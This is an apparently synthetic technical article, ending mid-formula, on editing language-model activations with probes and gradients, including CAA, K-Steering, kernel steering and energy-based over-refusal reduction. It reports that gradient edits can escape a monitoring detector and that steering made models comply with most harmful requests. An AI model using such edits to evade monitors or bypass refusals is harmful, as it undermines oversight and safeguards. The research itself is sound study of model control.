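# Targeted editing of language model internals guided by gradients and learned detectors

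## What do learned detectors and gradients each reveal inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces long lists of numbers in the process, and anyone who can run the model on their own machine can change them. Researchers do this to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it less toxic or less inclined to flatter its user. These edits need no new prompt and often no further training.

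It is hard to know which of a language model's internal numbers to change, and by how much. A detector is a small learned function that estimates from these numbers whether a concept such as toxicity is present. A gradient measures how quickly a chosen score, such as the model's preference for "yes" over "no", changes as each internal number changes. Editing methods that use these measurements aim for a narrower change than older methods, which change the internal numbers in the same way on every input.

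### The parts of a model that an edit can reach

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers; in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, written h from here on, is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

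x_next = x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

where A is the layer's attention block and M its MLP block. Because layers add to the stream, a vector that someone inserts at layer 13 becomes part of the input to every later layer. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. A higher logit means a more probable token.

The attention block consists of attention heads (32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B), which work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. Each head computes which positions to draw on and, separately, what to copy from them. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so an editor can shift or delete one head's contribution without changing the other 31.

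The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Each neuron in it has two weight vectors. The neuron computes a single number for how well the incoming activation matches the first vector, then adds the second to the stream in proportion to that number. An edit can raise, lower or zero this number for a single neuron.

All these parts compute with weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The model computes new activations for each input. An edit to activations lasts only while the code that makes it is running, but an edit to the weights stays in the model and carries over to any copy of it.

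### What a detector measures

The simplest detector is linear. It computes a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A score above zero usually counts as "concept present". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

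A probe is a detector trained on labelled examples. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study deep networks layer by layer, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate at deeper layers. To train a probe for truthfulness, a researcher collects true and false answers to questions, runs each through the unaltered model, and saves the activation at one layer, often at the last token. Logistic regression then fits w and b. It passes s(h) through a curve that maps any score to between 0 and 1, treats the result as the probability that the answer is true, and adjusts w and b to match these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of the fitting to see whether it learned anything general.

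*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) compares this recipe with a cruder one, the difference of means, which sets w to the average of the activations with the concept minus the average of those without it, and fits only b.

The two methods can give quite different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why with Fisher's discriminant, a classical formula for telling two groups apart. Suppose a concept raises two entries of h by 1 each, but the second entry has ten times the variance of the first for unrelated reasons. The difference of means is (1, 1). If the entries vary independently, Fisher's formula divides each difference by that entry's variance and gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.1), because the noisy second entry is little help in sorting examples. The concept still moves both entries equally,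 so a good direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the information is there in linear form, but it is limited evidence about the model. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also test probes on control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random. The later layers may also not use the direction that the probe found. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality". Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by intervening on it. Elazar and colleagues, whose work *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, located a feature's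 direction with a probe, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

### What a gradient measures

Let f be any score that the model computes from h: the logit of one token, the difference between two logits, or the score of a detector further up the stack. The gradient of f at h, written ∇f(h), is a vector with one entry for each entry of h, and each entry is the rate at which f rises as that number rises. For a small change d,

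f(h + d) ≈ f(h) + d·∇f(h)

Gradient-guided editing relies mainly on this first-order rule. Its error grows roughly with the square of the length of d, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. Among steps of the same small length, the one along the gradient raises f the most. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the rule by taking the gradient of the difference between the logits of two answer letters. This gives the direction that most steeply raises the odds of one letter over the other.

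Gradients also take little compute. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every attention head at once. Measuring how much each head in Llama 3.1 8B matters for an output by removing it would take 1,024 separate runs, one per head. Removing a component whose output is o means taking d = −o, so the rule predicts a change in f of about −o·∇f. Researchers use estimates like this as attribution scores to rank components, then test the top few by intervening on them.

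The testing is necessary because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to h. A score can be flat at the current activation and still fall sharply when a component is removed. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline (often zero) to the actual value. A gradient also varies with the input, while a probe's w stays fixed. Nor does a gradient identify a concept. The direction that raises the logit of "yes" fastest may have nothing to do with agreement.

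### Reading and changing, in two numbers

As a toy example of the difference, suppose h has two entries and the detector, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, sorts every example correctly. The detector's score is h₁. The model's output is f(h) = 0.1h₁ + 2h₂, so the gradient of f is (0.1, 2), with length about 2.0.

| Step of length 1 | Change in detector score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| along w, that is (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
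| along the gradient of f, about (0.05, 1.00) | about 0.05 | about 2.0 |

A step along w has its full effect on the detector's score but barely changes the output. Raising the output by 2 this way takes a step of length 20. That is harmless in the toy model because f is linear, but in a real network such a long step would move the activation far outside its usual range, where the first-order rule no longer holds and the text may become incoherent. The step along the gradient changes the output twenty times as much but barely changes the detector's score, so anyone relying on the detector to monitor the edit would miss it.

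*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that adding a direction for a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Directions for parity (odd or even) typically moved it by less than 0.01, although the concept was present inside the model. This mismatch between detecting a concept and steering with it is common enough that Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, treat detection and intervention as separate qualities of a feature.

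An early method combined the two measurements. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much a concept such as stripes matters when an image classifier recognises a zebra. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's direction, v. For each zebra picture, they computed ∇f·v, where f is the zebra logit. This applies the first-order rule to a small step towards "striped". Their score, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the product is positive.

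Even a random set of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier against new random images, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from one half. They found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. However, the score counts only whether each slope is positive and ignores its size. In the toy model ∇f·w is 0.1, which TCAV would count the same as a slope of 2. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size into account. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) later found that the concept vectors can also be inconsistent from layer to layer, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

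### Four choices, and the standard way of making them

TCAV measures a sensitivity and changes nothing. An edit has to commit itself on four points: the direction of the change, the site (which layer, heads or neurons), the timing (which inputs and tokens), and the strength. A formula that Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, use for edits to activations has a place for each:

h ← h + α·g(h)·v

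Here v is the direction, α is the strength, and g(h) is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets the timing. The site is the h that the formula changes.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the usual point of comparison. CAA grew out of a simpler method that subtracts the activations for one prompt ("Hate") from those for another ("Love") and adds the result, called the steering vector, to later runs. CAA uses hundreds of prompt pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at those letters. During generation, CAA adds a fixed multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one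 layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer to choose one, and layer 13 or its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger multipliers degraded the text, so they set a limit by judgement. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the model praised the idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

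CAA needs no gradient, and researchers still search for the best layer and strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that the best layers were between 11 and 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Raj then looked for the strongest setting that lowered none of three capability benchmarks by more than one percentage point. In 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of change, that setting was no steering at all.

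CAA makes the same change to a whole layer on every input. It does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, so it pushes a reply towards refusal just as strongly when the model was already going to refuse. It also shifts all the entries of h together. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that this is wasteful, because different entries influence different output tokens and the edit moves helpful and harmful ones at once.

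Gradients can identify part of what makes a steering vector act in unintended ways. Gao and colleagues built CAA vectors from questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then reassigned the letters. Under every reassignment, the edit favoured the old letter over the intended meaning. The component of the vector along a few gradients of the letter logits held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of this letter effect. On another dataset, of everyday moral judgements, the edit followed the meaning instead.

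Still, the blanket edit is a serious baseline. In Raj's tests, it raised the probability of the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

A targeted edit restricts the change to chosen components, tokens or inputs, or computes a new change for each input. Some methods narrow only one of these four choices, such as by shifting only the attention heads where a probe is accurate. Fereidouni and colleagues narrow two. Their edit acts only when a gate detects the unwanted concept, and it changes only the entries of h that distinguish the concept's presence from its absence and whose current values look more like its presence.

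| Choice | CAA | What a detector can supply | What a gradient can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | difference of means | its weight vector w | the steepest direction for the output at this input |
| Site | one layer, by trial | places where the concept is easiest to detect | components with high attribution scores |
| Timing | every token after the prompt | a gate that opens when s(h) passes a threshold | little alone: a steep slope does not mean that a change is needed |
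| Strength | one constant, by trial | a push in proportion to the score | a first estimate: wanted change ÷ length of the gradient |

In the toy model, the last entry gives a step of about 0.5 to raise the output by 1. In a real model this estimate needs checking, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a method that checks it by experiment. A classifier first determines whether the input concerns shutdown. If it does, a gradient supplies the direction, and the system tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest that changes the response enough and meets a condition on the probabilities of the answers. The trials take extra computation on each such input, but they let the system choose a strength based on how the model behaved at that distance, where the slope at the starting point may no longer predict its behavior.

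## How does a detector's gradient change an activation?

A detector's score depends on the activation, so the score has a gradient of its own, and an edit can follow that gradient until the detector reports something else. Let g be the detector and L a loss, a number that falls as the detector's output comes closer to the wanted label. The edit replaces h with

h' = h − α∇L(g(h))

where ∇L(g(h)) lists how fast the loss rises with each entry of h, and α sets the size of the step. Training a neural network uses the same calculation, but there the inputs stay fixed and the weights move. Here the weights of both the detector and the language model stay fixed and the activation moves. The later layers then carry on from h'.

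### Linear and non-linear detectors

A linear detector gives an activation h the score s(h) = w·h + b, so the gradient of s is w at every h. Any loss built on s therefore pushes h along w, and only the size of the push can vary. If the loss is −s, the edit always adds αw, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. With the logistic regression loss, the edit adds α(1 − p)w, where p is the probability that the detector gives to the wanted label. This is about 95% of the full push at a score of −3 and about 5% at +3, so the edit fades as p approaches 1.

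With a non-linear detector the direction changes as well. Suppose h has two entries and the detector's logit is their product, z = h₁·h₂, which is positive when the two entries have the same sign. No linear detector can do this job. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lack it, and both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference of means has length zero. The gradient of z is (h₂, h₁), which depends on the starting point:

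| Start | z | Gradient of z | After a step with α = 0.1 | New z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 1) | (1.2, 2.1) | 2.52 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | (2, −1) | (−0.8, 1.9) | −1.52 |

Both steps raise z by about 0.5, the first-order estimate, but they move the second entry in opposite directions. Recomputing the gradient between steps also helps, because the gradient changes along the way. Two steps of 0.1 from (1, 2) bring z to 3.13, while a single step of 0.2 brings it to 3.08. With a linear detector and a loss of −s, the two smaller steps would end at the same point as the single larger one.

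In all these cases, a small enough step guarantees only that the detector's output changes. The model's text changes only if later layers use what the detector measures.

### Early uses, from verbs to board games

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tried the update on an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The model often failed to make an English verb agree in number with its subject when other nouns stood between them. They trained detectors to predict from the activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences the model got wrong, these detectors were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared.

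The researchers paused the model just after the subject, compared the detector's prediction with the right answer, and changed the activations by one gradient step (α = 0.5) to reduce the error before the model continued. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsensical ones. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The edit lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed that of "suggests", which then scored higher. These results are good evidence that the LSTM relies on the information that the detectors detect, but the method is not a practical way to improve a model's grammar because the researchers had to supply the right answer.

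*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) turned the update into a way of writing text on a chosen topic or with a chosen sentiment. It starts from Bayes' rule,

p(x|a) ∝ p(x)·p(a|x)

where x is a text and a is an attribute such as "positive". The language model already supplies p(x), and a small classifier supplies p(a|x), so nobody has to retrain the language model. At each token, a backward pass from the classifier moves the model's activations towards a higher p(a|x). The classifier can be as simple as a word list, or one trained layer about a hundred-thousandth the size of the language model. Human and automatic evaluations both found that the samples took on the intended topics and sentiments.

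*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) says that about ten gradient steps are usual and that users can combine several classifiers. Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities is equivalent to adding their log-probabilities, so their gradients add too. The main drawback is the computation needed to backpropagate through the language model. Most later methods place the detector at the layer they edit, so the gradient passes only through the detector.

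Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, found a case where changing the detector's prediction did not change the model's output. They gave BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, sentences with two readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank takes "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if the dog's fall is a separate statement. Their detectors were probes that estimated a sentence's grammatical tree from the activations, for instance by predicting how many branches lie between two words. They then used gradient descent to adjust the activations towards each of the two trees in separate runs, stopping after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement.

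When a three-layer probe for distances in the tree guided the edits, the plural tree made plural verbs more likely. The increase was significant at layers 6 to 14 and some others. A linear version worked less well, and a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect.

In a BERT model trained further to answer questions, edits guided by the probes had no consistent effect. The probes still decoded syntax trees accurately, and the researchers could decode the intended tree from the edited activations. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model does not use the syntax the probes detect, but acknowledge that the result cannot prove this. The search ran for thousands of unrestricted steps, so it may also have found changes that only the probe responds to.

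The board game Othello allows a stricter test, because the rules determine which outputs are right. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. It has eight layers, activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, according to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studies the same model. Non-linear detectors classified discs as black or white from the activations more accurately than linear ones did. The researchers changed the activation by gradient descent until the detector classified a disc as the other colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal with that disc flipped.

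The 2023 follow-up showed how much the need for a non-linear detector can depend on the labels. When each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear detector was enough, and adding a fixed vector could flip a disc. This fits the product example above. A disc's colour depends on whose turn it is and on whether the disc belongs to that player. If each of these is written as +1 or −1, the colour is their product. A detector for the product has to be non-linear, even though a linear detector can be enough for each factor. When a linear edit fails, it may be worth trying other labels before training a more complex detector.

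Later work has strengthened the case that language models trained on Othello have an internal representation of the board that can be edited. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labels.

### K-Steering: one classifier for several behaviours

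Many applications need more than one change at a time, such as a reply that is both concise and expert. The obvious approach, adding the two steering vectors, works less well when the vectors partly cancel each other. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found this conflict in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions).

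Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaced the separate vectors with the gradient of a single classifier and called the method K-Steering. The classifier is an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units and one output logit per behaviour. It learns from labelled activations at the last token of a text, over 30 passes through the data. During steering, the loss is

L = −(mean logit of the wanted behaviours) + (mean logit of the unwanted ones)

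and the activation moves in repeated steps,

h ← h − αγᵏ∇L(h), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where γ is a decay rate that makes later steps shorter. The simplest version takes one step at one layer.

The loss uses raw logits, so the push does not fade as the classifier becomes confident, whereas it would with the loss used in logistic regression. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The network's gradient therefore stays constant until some unit switches on or off, so two similar activations often receive exactly the same push.

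K-Steering applies the classifier to every token and averages the loss over all of them. Because the classifier scores each token separately, averaging only divides each token's gradient by the number of tokens, and the gradient's direction at one token does not depend on the classifier's output at the others. Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless present the averaging as a way to take the whole text into account, which suits a property like tone.

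**Removing a behaviour.** For this, K-Steering offers a one-step alternative without a strength setting. Let v be the gradient of the unwanted behaviour's mean logit. The edit is

h' = h − 2·(h·v / v·v)·v

Subtracting the component of h along v once would remove it. Subtracting it twice reverses that component, which reflects h and keeps its length unchanged. For the detector z = h₁·h₂ at h = (1, 2), the gradient v is (2, 1), and the reflection moves h to (−2.2, 0.4), reducing z from 2 to −0.88.

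The formula reflects the activation whether or not the behaviour is present. At (−1, 2), where z is already −2, the reflection lands on (2.2, 0.4) and raises z to 0.88. An edit meant to remove the behaviour would then add it, which is a good reason to gate the edit. In tests on ten debating styles, such as arguing by analogy or shifting the burden of proof, reflection beat deleting a difference-of-means direction on six. On six conversational tones, it did worse on five and tied on one. Most of the gaps were under 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on the expert tone reflection scored 0.43 and deletion scored 0.70.

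Oozeer and colleagues set the steering strength α by binary search, separately for every combination of behaviours. Starting from a range of roughly 0.1 to 1,024, they steer the model with the middle value and have another language model, GPT-4o-Mini, rate the text's coherence from 0 to 100. If the rating is above the threshold, they continue in the upper half of the range; if it is below, they continue in the lower half. Twelve rounds narrow the range to a width of about 0.25. They keep the largest α that still gives coherent text, assuming that this makes the behaviour as visible as possible. The search doesn't test whether the behaviour has appeared.

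**Results.** The researchers compared the method with two others on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using the same strength search for each method. For CAA, they averaged the vectors when there were several target behaviours. For Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which learns 256 steering vectors, they picked the best match for each behaviour. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the target behaviours compared with the unedited model, as scored by a classifier on the model's final layer.

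| Behaviours at once | Method | Tones: OLMo | Tones: Llama | Tones: Mistral | Debate: OLMo | Debate: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | DCT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | DCT | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
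| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | DCT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering has the highest score in 13 of the 15 settings and ties with DCT in one. For two tones at once on Mistral, CAA scores 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09, although Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering beats CAA throughout. K-Steering was designed for combinations of behaviours, but its large leads are all for single behaviours. With three behaviours at once, it never gains more than 0.09.

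The researchers also checked for damage on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With K-Steering, both models scored the same as they did unedited (0.579 for OLMo and 0.573 for Llama), for one, two and three tones. With CAA, scores fell by up to 0.045. A perfect match in all six K-Steering averages is a little suspicious. The edit could be harmless, or it could have barely changed the model on questions of this kind.

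K-Steering lost its advantage over CAA when it edited every layer at once. The researchers trained the classifier on layer 14 of the Llama model, used it at all layers, and had an LLM judge score the text. Over six pairs of debating styles, K-Steering won two, CAA won two and two were tied, with most scores near 0.8. With up to ten steps, K-Steering reached similar scores at smaller values of α, but the computation grew in proportion to the number of steps. Large values of α made the text incoherent.

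### Can a classifier judge edits made with a classifier?

The scores in the table come from a classifier with the same design and training method as the one that guides K-Steering. However, Oozeer and colleagues trained the scoring classifier on separate data, applied it to the final layer instead of the edited one, and never used its gradient for steering, so K-Steering cannot optimize against its particular weights.

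A classifier at the final layer may still pick up the inserted change directly, whether or not the text changed, because part of the inserted change can travel intact along the residual stream. CAA's vectors travel in the same way, but K-Steering chooses its direction to raise a classifier's logits, and a second classifier with similar training may well respond to similar directions. The researchers also used the final-layer classifier to choose which layer to edit for both K-Steering and CAA, so the scores partly reflect that selection.

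A judge that reads only the text avoids this. In each of the 15 settings, Oozeer and colleagues took the combination of behaviours on which the classifier's scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most, and asked an LLM judge which method had done better. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of the 15 cases. Coin flips would do at least that well about 15% of the time, and agreement should have been easiest in these cases. The judge agreed in eight of the ten cases with one or two behaviours and in two of the five with three. For single debating styles on Llama, the classifier's averages were 0.56 for K-Steering and 0.02 for CAA, while the judge's were 0.37 and 0.38.

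Ghasemi and colleagues later re-tested K-Steering with GPT-4o-Mini as the judge, scoring each tone from 0 to 10. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that both teams used, K-Steering raised the average score for a single tone from 3.80 to 4.59, while CAA raised it to 5.75. For two tones, K-Steering scored 4.91, slightly below the unedited model's 5.06, and CAA scored 5.72. Across three models and one to three tones, CAA scored higher than K-Steering in all nine comparisons, and K-Steering scored lower than the unedited model in five.

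This is not a neutral test either, because Ghasemi and colleagues were introducing a competing method, which rotates activations instead of following a gradient. They used five of the tones. On one of their models, Qwen2.5 7B, the text steered by K-Steering was as coherent as the unedited text and scored almost the same for tone, so the search may have settled on a step too small to have much effect. A small step does not explain the result on the small Llama model, where steering towards a single tone lowered coherence from 90.4 to 83.6, more than CAA did. The edit was clearly changing that model's text without producing much of the tone.

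Steering is meant to change the text, so the judges' evaluations of the text should count for more than the classifier's scores. Those evaluations don't establish that K-Steering outperforms CAA. The classifier's scores show the weaker result that the gradient moves activations to where classifiers detect the behaviour.

### Steering fields made from stored examples

*Beyond Linear Steering* trains its classifier first and takes the gradient afterwards. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, build the detector directly from stored activations and train nothing. They collect a set A of activations with the behaviour to suppress and a set B with the behaviour to bring out, and score an activation x by its similarity to each:

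Π(x) = (mean of k(x, b) over B) − (mean of k(x, a) over A)

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two activations are. If k is the dot product, the gradient of Π is the mean of B minus the mean of A at every x, so the method reduces to the difference of means. The default choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and by default it is the median distance between the stored examples. The gradient of this kernel is k(x, y)·(y − x)/σ², an arrow from x to the stored example that gets weaker with distance beyond σ. Each example in B pulls the activation towards itself, and each one in A pushes it away.

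A one-dimensional case shows what this adds. Suppose two examples of the wanted behaviour are at −2 and +2, one example of the unwanted behaviour is at 0, and σ is 1. Both means are 0, so the difference of means gives no direction. At x = 0.5, the wanted examples contribute a net of about 0.19 to the gradient and the unwanted example contributes 0.44, for a total of 0.63. At x = −0.5, the gradient is −0.63. Each activation therefore moves toward the wanted example on its own side, which no single steering vector could achieve.

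Abdullaev and colleagues usually take one step and scale it to a fixed length, so the gradient determines only the direction. This makes the strength easier to set, but it discards the information in the gradient's size. Far from all stored examples, the Gaussian gradient is almost zero, a sign that the examples provide little evidence about how to edit an activation there. The scaled edit still moves such an activation as far as any other. They acknowledge a related limitation, which is that every token gets the same number of steps, even if it is already close to the wanted examples.

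The main test used multiple-choice questions on six behaviours from the CAA dataset. A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and the edit had to bring it out anyway. The figures below are averages in per cent. For the kernel method, the kernel was chosen from five types for each behaviour, using 50 questions separate from the 50 test questions.

| | Gemma-2 9B: target answer | Gemma-2 9B: general benchmarks | Mistral 7B: target answer | Mistral 7B: general benchmarks |
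|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Difference of means | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| Kernel method | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

The kernel method clearly helped on Mistral, but most of the gain came from a few behaviours. The largest contribution came from a preference for immediate over delayed rewards, where the probability of the target answer was 84%, compared with 44% for the difference of means. For sycophancy, the method made almost no difference on either model. On Gemma its lead was small, and another method by some of the same researchers, which first sorts the examples into clusters, did slightly better at 84.4%. All of these edits considerably reduced general ability, as the last column for each model shows.

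Part of the benefit may have come from having more kernels to choose from. With the Gaussian kernel alone, the figures are 82.5% on Gemma and 70.5% on Mistral. Choosing a kernel using only 50 questions was also unreliable. The kernel chosen for the survival-instinct behaviour on Gemma scored 75.5% in the final test, when any of the other four would have scored about 82%. Abdullaev and colleagues say they have no principled way of choosing a kernel for a given task.

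The method also depends on comparing each activation with all the stored examples. In a test of whether steering could make models comply with harmful requests, the full version succeeded on 96% of prompts for Qwen2.5 7B and 94% for Llama 3.1 8B. Approximating the kernel from 64 of the 256 stored examples, a common shortcut, reduced these rates to 22% and 3%. On the multiple-choice questions, the same shortcut caused no comparable drop and improved results for two of the six behaviours.

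A related method uses a kernel but not a detector's gradient. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) map activations into a space of polynomial features, move them along a straight line there, and map the result back, which gives a curved path through the original space. On artificial data with controlled curvature, this method beat linear steering mainly when the curvature was high. Raval, Song and colleagues also estimated distances between real activations along the surface on which the data seem to lie. Many of these differed substantially from the straight-line distances, by amounts that varied with the concept. In the harmful-requests test, Abdullaev and colleagues got almost no effect from the method at settings that kept the text fluent, but they gave it 256 examples, while the original tests used 1,500 to 2,000.

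### Steering by energy

Some goals require a detector that responds to a combination of two properties. A chat model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but a steering vector for refusal shifts replies to both in the same direction. If "harmful" and "refuses" are each +1 and their opposites are −1, a reply is appropriate when the product of the two values is positive, and the detector z = h₁·h₂ computes such a product. If the activations encode the two properties along separate directions, no linear detector can separate appropriate replies from inappropriate ones.

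Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, train a detector for this combination. They call its output E(h) an energy, low for good activations and high for bad ones. The good activations come from helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones, and the bad activations come from the two kinds of mistake. The detector is a four-layer MLP, one for each layer of the language model, trained on replies to 2,000 prompts. In each training step it sees one good activation h⁺ and several bad ones h⁻, and minimises

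−log [ exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(−E(h⁻)/τ)) ]

The fraction is close to 1 when the good activation has much lower energy than all the bad ones. The constant τ, set to 0.1, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in energy. While the language model generates text, the edit moves the activation in the direction that lowers its energy, h' = h − η∇E(h), where η has the same role as α. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method takes three such steps at each of 15 layers for every token. Jiang and colleagues report that this increased the average reply time only from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

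Editing activations with the detector's gradient raised the share of harmless but refusal-prone prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 57.3% to 82.6%, while compliance with harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection fell from 10.7% to 9.4%. Deleting a single refusal direction raised compliance on the harmless prompts to 76.6% but also raised it on the harmful ones to 14.6%, as one would expect if a linear edit can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. A simpler three-layer detector reached 78.4% on the harmless prompts, so the quality of the detector matters too. On Llama 2 7B, however, compliance with HarmBench prompts rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

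Jiang and colleagues labelled a training reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and their main tests counted refusals the same way. The tests may therefore not measure refusal fairly, since the edit could have learned in part to avoid these phrases. A reply that dodges the question without using any of them would count as compliance, and the reported figures don't show how many replies did this.

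Jiang and colleagues also expect the edit to have little effect on ordinary text, because activations from ordinary prompts lie in low-energy regions where the push is negligible. However, the push depends on the slope of the energy, and the training loss only compares energies, so it doesn't ensure that low-energy regions are flat. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score stayed at 68.1%, as they expected, and its score on a mathematics test fell by only 0.2 points. When they trained the detector on a different set of prompts, the MMLU score fell to 66.7%, so the protection depends at least partly on the detector's training examples.

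## How are the attention heads, layers and tokens to edit chosen?

Most of the detector-guided edits described so far change the whole residual stream at one or more layers, which the researchers usually chose by trial and error. That is much harder with the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, so editing individual heads requires a score to rank them. Some methods rank heads by how accurately a detector can identify the concept from each head's activations. Others rank them by how much changing each head would alter the model's output, usually estimated with a gradient. The two rankings can differ widely, because a head may carry information that later layers never use.

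### Heads where a detector works well

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose attention heads by probe accuracy in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). They worked with LLaMA 7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes identified true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave them, and ITI is meant to close this gap.

Li and colleagues joined each question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs. They ran each pair through the model, saved the output of every head at the last token, and trained one probe per head on four fifths of the data. The remaining fifth gave each probe's accuracy. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. ITI edits only the K heads with the most accurate probes. At every generated token, it adds to each of these heads' outputs the vector

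α·σ·θ

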